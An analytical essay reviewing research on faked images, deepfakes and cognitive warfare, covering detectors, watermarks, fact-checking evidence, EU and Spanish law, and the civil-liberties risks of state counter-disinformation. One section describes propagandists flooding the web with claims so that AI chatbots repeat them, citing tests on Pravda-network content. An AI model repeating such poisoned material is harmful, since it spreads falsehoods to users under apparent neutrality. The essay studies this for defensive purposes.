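The 2021 article takes its main figures from Garimella and Eckles, who collected images from thousands of public WhatsApp groups in India around the 2019 election and labelled samples of them. About 13% of the images were known misinformation. The article reports that 34% of those were merely out of context, 30% were satirical memes and 10% had been retouched by traditional means. It contrasts the 13% with a "general prevalence" of 10%. However, one abstract of *Images and Misinformation in Political Groups* gives about 10% for the same finding, so the two numbers may be versions of a single result. The figures describe public political groups and can't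 be applied to private chats.

The pandemic study by Brennen and his co-authors supports the same conclusion. Items that reworked real material received 87% of the social media interactions in their sample, and they found no deepfakes. The 2021 article also says that interest groups produced about 20% of the false content and received almost 70% of the interactions, but the study was describing politicians, celebrities and other prominent people, who need no special technique to reach a large audience.

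Gómez-de-Ágreda and colleagues forecast that deepfakes would spread because programs and computing power would become cheaper, and because software that caught simple manipulations would push manipulators to make better ones. Costs fell quickly. In *Taxonomía de la inteligencia artificial en el entorno cognitivo de los conflictos*, Flores-Vivar, Gómez-de-Ágreda and Gómez-López (2023) wrote that realistic manipulation of images and video now took a few mouse clicks.

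The use of AI in disinformation has grown more slowly than access to it. León and colleagues cite the European Union's diplomatic service, which found that AI was becoming more common in foreign influence operations but called this an evolution rather than a revolution. In its assessment, AI made content cheaper to produce, but existing responses still worked. Meta reported that in the major elections of 2024, AI content about politics and social issues made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated. Both assessments predate the cheap, convincing video generators of 2025 and 2026, and Meta had an interest in reporting a low number.

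More recent fakes range across the whole scale. After a military helicopter and a passenger plane collided over Washington in January 2025, social media users named a transgender pilot as one of the dead. León and colleagues explain that the posts used pictures of a real woman who had nothing to do with the crash. She posted a video to show she was alive. Their report also reproduces a video, generated entirely by software, of a "war correspondent" describing the effects of an Iranian attack on Israel.

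These examples show which methods are in use, but not how often people use each one. Deepfakes have spread, as forecast, but they have not necessarily replaced simpler methods. Flores-Vivar and colleagues give a good reason to doubt that they have, arguing that the continuing success of crude fakes shows that a manipulator gains more from understanding the audience's weaknesses than from better engineering.

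### Whether the technique still points to the actor

The 2021 paper stated that the most sophisticated technology was, for the time being, in the hands of states and large corporations, though the voice fraud was already an exception. The 2023 article is inconsistent on this point. It first says that synthetic content still requires large investments and a good deal of time, then that realistic fakes take only a few clicks. It also compares the technology to nuclear weapons, because its sophistication helps to give states back their monopoly over one kind of force. Events have supported the claim that realistic fakes take only a few clicks.

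In 2025, fake speeches by Ibrahim Traoré, the military ruler of Burkina Faso, circulated widely online. Full Fact's *Footage showing Burkina Faso leader is likely deepfake* concluded that one of them was almost certainly AI-generated. On the 2021 grid, a deepfake that promotes a political leader suggests that a state or a party is behind it. HumAngle's *The Deepfakes Moving Africa Carry European Fingerprints* examined seven of the fake Traoré speeches and traced the earliest uploads to three YouTube channels, two of them created only in March 2025. Either a government or someone who wants views could run such a channel, and the quality of the video no longer helps to tell which.

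The inference fails in the other direction too. If the American officials were right about Qatar, a state caused a diplomatic crisis with a few paragraphs of invented text, which took no skill to forge even though the break-in was skilled.

The scale of manipulation still helps an investigator choose how to check an image. They can look for the original of a photograph that may be out of context, find the uncropped version of a partial one, and examine a suspected deepfake for technical traces. But the scale is a poor guide to urgency. It doesn't even show whether the message is false, since, as León and colleagues point out, a computer-generated presenter can read accurate news.

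Gómez de Ágreda and his co-authors discuss a false report of an attack on the Pentagon that suggests better criteria. On 22 May 2023 a fake account with a verification mark, apparently linked to Bloomberg News, posted the story with a picture that was probably AI-generated, and financial markets reacted. The post was urgent because the account looked credible and traders act quickly. A defender with little time would do better to ask how many people are seeing an image and what decision depends on it. The co-authors come close to this when they write that the intended effects matter more than the technique.

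### Machines as an audience

The 2023 taxonomy classifies military and malicious uses of AI by purpose. Some systems analyse data to help commanders understand a situation better. Others produce content to influence an audience, act directly on human perception through technologies such as virtual reality, or guide weapons. Flores-Vivar and colleagues argue that all four uses deserve similar scrutiny, although public debate has concentrated on weapons.

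The 2021 definition of the cognitive domain already counted software among the targets. The 2023 taxonomy adds that machines, like people, are vulnerable to both disinformation and data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a system relies on. León and colleagues build on this by distinguishing attacks aimed at the mind from attacks on technology that reach the mind indirectly. They also list four ways AI affects disinformation: it increases the quantity, improves the quality, makes messages more personal and produces plausible falsehoods that nobody intended.

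In their example of such a mistake, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, attributed photographs of malnourished children in Gaza to the 2017 famine in Yemen. Fact-checkers at the Spanish broadcaster RTVE confirmed that the photographs were genuine. In the terms of the 2021 classification, the chatbot had wrongly labelled real images as out of context. People who wanted to dismiss the photographs could now cite an apparently neutral authority, which is a new source of the liar's dividend.

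Propagandists can also try to cause such errors. In *La mentira ya tiene inteligencia artificial*, an opinion article in Diario Sabemos (2026), Josep Jover describes a method of publishing the same claims across the internet until search engines find them and AI assistants repeat them, preferably with a link.

There is evidence that people attempt this, but the size of the effect is disputed. In March 2025 the monitoring company NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false stories from Pravda, a Moscow-based network of websites, in 33% of its tests. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues found in their own test that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. The references appeared mostly when the question was about something reliable outlets had hardly covered.

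Machines are therefore targets, according to the 2023 article. A shortage of information makes an anxious public receptive to rumours, and it also leaves a chatbot with little to quote except propaganda.

### Forecasts up to 2030

León and colleagues divide the history of cognitive warfare into four technological phases. The analogue phase lasted until 1980 and the digital one until 2015. The present "intelligent" phase, in which AI can tailor disinformation to individuals, runs until 2030. After that they expect a "neurocognitive" phase that combines AI with devices able to read or stimulate the brain.

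They highlight four possible events before the end of the decade, and give each a probability below 50%:

- an international agreement to limit AI in cognitive warfare, with the first steps around 2027
- a combination of quantum computing and AI powerful enough to simulate a brain and show in real time how it responds to stimulation
- routine use of mental prostheses by healthy people
- direct brain-to-brain communication in defence operations

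They think voluntary codes of conduct are more likely than a formal agreement, and they expect brain-to-brain communication to get as far as controlled experiments.

A footnote describes the probabilities as the author's subjective opinion, and the report gives no method for reaching them. "Below 50%" covers both a remote possibility and a nearly even chance, so the estimates would be hard to prove wrong. They also help little in deciding which images to examine today, because three of the four concern quantum computing or neurotechnology. The fourth concerns the agreement on limits, and any first steps toward it should be visible in 2027.

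## How he would have a democracy defend itself

In 2021 Gómez-de-Ágreda and colleagues proposed six defences against faked images and the campaigns that use them: honest public communication, discretion with one's own pictures, education, detection technology, credible journalism and law. They think none is enough alone, because a manipulator exploits psychology and social divisions as well as software. They also say a fast response is critical, because a fake has to hold up only until people have acted on it. They compare this to the supposed evidence with which the United States justified invading Iraq in 2003.

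### Communication, discretion and education

Disinformation fills gaps in public information, so a government that speaks early and truthfully leaves fewer of them. In the pandemic sample of Brennen and his co-authors, 39% of the false or misleading items made claims about what public authorities were doing or had decided. Gómez-de-Ágreda and colleagues misreport this as disinformation that uses the credibility of bodies such as the World Health Organization. The actual finding supports their argument better, because an authority can announce its own decisions before others make false claims about them.

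Communication fails where people already distrust the speaker, as it did with the Gabonese president's New Year address. Officials may also not yet know the truth, or may find it embarrassing.

In the article's conclusions, the authors call discretion with one's own images the first and principal defence, although their section on countermeasures starts with communication. They reason that forgers need raw material and that social networks supply an almost unlimited amount. They also pass on Philip Howard's suggestion that people should worry less about what they knowingly post than about metadata, the automatic records that reveal habits they are unaware of. This is sensible advice for a private person who fears fraud or a pornographic face swap, but it does little for a democracy. A president or a general can't keep their face and voice off the internet, and people who are discreet with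 their own images can still be deceived by fakes of others.

The 2021 article's case for education relies on the Media Literacy Index of 2018, which it says shows a direct correlation between education, critical judgement and press freedom. But the index ranks countries by combining indicators such as school results and press freedom. The ranking is based on the assumption that these protect people, and it doesn't measure whether they do.

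Better evidence has appeared since. Priyadarshi Amar, Sumitra Badrinathan and colleagues (2025) tested a classroom course on misinformation with more than 13,500 pupils in the Indian state of Bihar. The pupils became better at telling true information from false, the improvement lasted at least four months, and some of what they learned had passed to their parents. This strongly supports education, but a course takes months to teach, so it can't be used in time to counter a fake that is already spreading.

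### Whether facts can defeat a falsehood

Gómez-de-Ágreda and colleagues claim that supplying verified facts generally does not work against disinformation. Citing Hannah Arendt, they argue that the audience is immersed in an emotional experience and rejects any argument that threatens it. A defender should therefore expose the emotional frame and let the audience reject it.

Experiments contradict the first half of this. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood (2021) tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain. Reading a fact-check reduced belief in the falsehood by 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

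Conspiracy theories should be a harder test, since believers are often strongly attached to them. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. Each then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which replied to the evidence they had given. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

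In a 2025 follow-up, the same researchers varied the chatbot's instructions to find out why it worked. It remained effective under most of them, but not when they told it to persuade without facts and evidence. If the 2021 article were right, removing the facts should have made the chatbot only slightly less persuasive. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that checkable claims can persuade even when they are false, so a liar can use the same method.

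The second half of the claim has some support. Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and colleagues (2022) made short videos that explain manipulation techniques, including emotional language, without correcting any particular story. This approach is close to what the 2021 article recommends. They showed two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube and asked viewers a test question within a day. Among about 22,000 people, those who had seen a video recognised the technique about 5 percentage points more often than a control group. The gain is small, however, and recognising a technique in a quiz does not show that a viewer would resist it.

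Much of the effect of advance warnings may also come from the facts they include. Before people in the United States and Brazil saw new claims of electoral fraud, John Carey, Brian Fogarty and colleagues (2025) told them what kinds of rumour to expect and how officials keep elections secure. Confidence in the elections rose and belief in fraud fell. The information about security seems to have had more effect than the warning itself.

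The evidence supports a narrower version of the emotional argument, that facts can correct a belief without changing the loyalty behind it. During the 2016 American campaign, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed people corrections of false statements by Donald Trump. His supporters' factual beliefs became more accurate, but their opinion of him didn't change. Correcting the belief may be enough for a government that wants people to know whether a bridge is open or a vaccine is safe. The larger practical problem is reach. Participants in these experiments read the corrections because researchers showed them, but on social networks corrections spread less widely than the stories they correct.

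### Detectors, watermarks and provenance labels

The 2021 article cites a University of Michigan system that identified false news with 76% success, compared with 70% for people, and the image detector ResNext, which reached 95%. Gómez-de-Ágreda and colleagues did not expect such figures to last. They argue that forgers and detectors alternately gain the advantage, as attackers and defenders do in cybersecurity.

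The results of the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a competition they mention, supported their view within weeks of their first draft. The best accuracy was about 83% on the public test videos, but no entry did better than 65% on videos the competitors hadn't seen. In 2025 Nuria Chandra and colleagues tested detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. Compared with older test sets, the scores of leading open-source detectors fell by about half on video and nearly as much on sound and images. Commercial detectors did better, though still not as well as human forensic analysts. Untrained people can't reliably spot fakes either. Alexander Diel and colleagues (2024) pooled 56 studies and found average accuracy of 55.5%, close to guessing.

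León and colleagues report scores of 98% and 99% for two newer systems that classify news texts. The same caution applies, because a classifier's training data does not cover events that happen after it is trained. The researchers add that these tools should not replace human checking.

A watermark avoids the guessing, because the company that makes the generator hides a signal in everything the generator produces. The 2021 article predicted that forgers would learn to tamper with watermarks as well. In 2025 Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo published UnMarker, a tool that strips watermarks from images and needs no information about how the watermarks were made. They reported that it defeated Google's SynthID in 79% of cases, a figure Google disputed. Forgers can also avoid watermarks by using a generator that doesn't add them.

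Provenance labels are signed records attached to a file that show where it came from and how it was edited. Their weak point has been the platforms. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video carrying such a record to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything, and it put the notice in the description, where few would look.

An image with a valid watermark is almost certainly synthetic, but an image without one may be real or synthetic. Provenance may be more useful to honest people, because a politician will find it harder to dismiss a real recording as fake if the camera signed the file.

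### Journalism and the law

Gómez-de-Ágreda and colleagues conclude that journalists with good reputations are more valuable because anyone can now publish. A reputation takes years to build, and they call it the only real barrier left to entering the news business. Forgers get around this barrier by copying or hacking a newspaper's website.

Fact-checkers also depend on companies that can drop them. According to León and colleagues, Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end outside fact-checking in the United States and let users add notes to misleading posts. The European Commission replied that in the EU a very large platform must assess the risks before making such a change.

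The 2021 article identifies three legal difficulties. Investigators often can't establish who made a fake. Minor offences multiply faster than anyone can investigate them. Legislators also have to separate abuse from free expression, and falsity is often not what makes a statement punishable. The authors also report the view that existing law covers most crimes people commit with deepfakes. Their example of new legislation, the American Malicious Deep Fake Prohibition Act of 2018, never passed.

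The EU has since avoided part of this problem by regulating companies instead of speakers. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, or face fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The Act doesn't make disinformation illegal, and regulators can enforce it without identifying a story's author. Since July 2025 the Commission has also used a previously purely voluntary code of conduct on disinformation as a benchmark for compliance.

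X received the first fine, of 120 million euros, in December 2025, partly because it sells its verification mark to anyone, which misleads users about who is behind an account. In 2023, a false report of an attack on the Pentagon spread from an account with such a mark. However, the case against X took two years, which is too slow for someone who has to respond within an hour.

The AI Act's labelling duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Companies must mark what their generators produce in a form that software can read, and anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose it. Parliament and the Council agreed in May to move the marking deadline to 2 December 2026 for generators already on sale, so there has been little time to see the results. The disclosure duty doesn't cover people acting privately (the attention seekers on the 2021 grid), and a hostile intelligence service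 will ignore it, so it should mostly affect companies and political parties.

Spain started with a ministerial order in autumn 2020 that set up a government committee against disinformation. The opposition called the committee a Ministry of Truth. The Supreme Court upheld the order in 2021. Ballesteros Martín, who directed the national security department at the time, recounts in *La lucha contra las campañas de desinformación* (2023) that the department brought together press associations, broadcasters, fact-checkers, academics and lawyers in five working groups during the same period.

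Those meetings led to a permanent national forum, which the cabinet created in May 2021, according to the Departamento de Seguridad Nacional's *Foro contra las campañas de desinformación* (2023). Six of its members represent the public administration and ten represent civil society, journalism, universities and the communications industry. Contributors to the forum's studies write in a personal capacity and do not commit any institution to their views. Its 2023 volume discusses the unwanted effects of censorship.

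The government has also drafted tougher rules. In March 2025 the cabinet approved a draft law that would fine companies for failing to label AI-generated content. In January 2026 it approved another, which would treat a deepfake made without the subject's consent as a violation of that person's rights.

### A culture of defence, and nine recommendations

Gómez de Ágreda's later work places these measures in a wider programme. *Desinformación y defensa* (2024), which he edited with Aguado, de Haro de San Mateo and Marta Pérez-Escolar, brings together media researchers and military specialists. The four editors wrote the concluding chapter, whose title proposes a culture of defence and security as a guarantee against disinformation. The book is concerned with both a flow of information that keeps democracy workable and a defence policy able to meet new threats. The editors want both to belong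 to a "democratic culture of defence" centred on the citizen's sovereignty.

The phrase "culture of defence" appears in Spain's National Defence Act of 2005, which requires the Ministry of Defence to promote such a culture so that Spaniards know, value and identify with their history and with the work of the armed forces. This is a campaign to shape opinion, though an open and lawful one. The editors instead emphasise the citizen's sovereignty, which implies people who judge for themselves and may judge the ministry harshly. The 2021 article combines the two ideas. It calls for training citizens to recognise manipulation, but also says that resilience depends on firm identification with society's values and on the credibility of its leaders.

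The 2025 report is much more specific. León and colleagues think Spain has concentrated on cyber defence and neglected the AI tools needed for cognitive warfare. They make nine recommendations:

- give the Joint Cyberspace Command AI tools to detect disinformation campaigns and false news quickly and to prevent their spread
- strengthen the armed forces' intelligence centre, so that it can warn of international crises
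- train more specialists
- add the cognitive domain to the forces' multi-domain operations
- test AI tools for dealing with false news in controlled settings, with companies and universities
- monitor how the great powers use AI in cognitive warfare
- include the relevant civil and military technologies in state research programmes
- work with the media, oblige them to use verification tools, and run public awareness campaigns
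- change the law so that the police, the media and public bodies have the staff and equipment they need

Seven of the nine recommendations concern military capabilities, specialist staff or technology. Educating the public, which the 2021 article considered essential, is now half of one recommendation. The change partly reflects the brief, since this was a supplement to a report on AI in the defence sector. But the 2021 article warned that technology was only part of the answer, and the evidence on detectors since then does not support giving it a larger role.

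### When the state defends its citizens' beliefs

The recommendation for the Cyberspace Command raises the most serious objection to the programme, which is that a state that treats its citizens' beliefs as territory to defend may end up managing their opinions. The chapter presents its recommendations as a defence against foreign interference, but the command would look for "false news" in general. Foreign campaigns also increasingly use domestic voices, so soldiers would have to monitor what Spaniards say to one another to find those campaigns.

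The legal scholar Henning Lahmann makes this argument in detail in *European Security and the Threat of ‘Cognitive Warfare’* (Verfassungsblog, 2024). A system that follows campaigns across platforms would probably have to learn from large amounts of personal data. It would also have to distinguish foreign agents from citizens who spread the same story for their own reasons and have a right to do so. Lahmann asks at what point the 2023 panic over bedbugs in Paris, which Russian operatives exploited but presumably didn't start, became cognitive warfare. Social networks already use software to moderate posts, but their users accepted that in a contract, and citizens have no such contract with the state.

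Lahmann adds that official intervention can backfire. He imagines someone who dislikes the government receiving an automatic phone alert that a story about a Covid-19 vaccine is false and part of a Russian campaign. The alert might well confirm the story for that person. He returned to the subject with Custers and Scott in *The fundamental rights risks of countering cognitive warfare with artificial intelligence* (2025).

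The 2021 article makes the objection harder to dismiss. Gómez-de-Ágreda and colleagues write that disinformation is so temptingly effective that both sides in a conflict typically use it. They cite Howard's count of at least 70 countries with teams that spread disinformation on social networks, some of which target their own country's population. In their Iraq example, a democratic government misled the public. A defender who can find a narrative and stop it spreading also has most of the tools needed to promote one.

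León and colleagues quote Lahmann's warning and accept that the risks are real, but say these cannot stop governments from acting, and that governments must find the necessary balance. They concede that this is not easy, and that it is still an open question how to protect people while preserving democratic freedoms. They also call an agreed ethical framework for cognitive warfare an urgent goal. Yet in their nine recommendations they do not ask for one, or mention a court, an independent regulator or a limit on what the Cyberspace Command may monitor.

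Their reply is partly fair, because doing nothing also does harm. But it doesn't address who decides where the balance lies, which is the point of the objection. The objection also applies to some defences more than others. Monitoring and suppression require knowing what particular citizens believe, or something close to it, but a ministry can publish its decisions promptly and a school can teach pupils to check a source without knowing this.

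In *Periodismo y amenazas híbridas*, Aznar (2025), a fellow officer, considers censorship and content regulation of very limited use in open Western societies, and wants any response to rest on effective rules and judicial supervision. He writes that doubt produces tolerance, and that freedom rests on tolerance. Judicial supervision takes time, though, and Gómez-de-Ágreda and colleagues consider speed the critical element. The government could be free to answer a false story within minutes but need a judge's order to remove one, although some fakes would do their damage before the order came.
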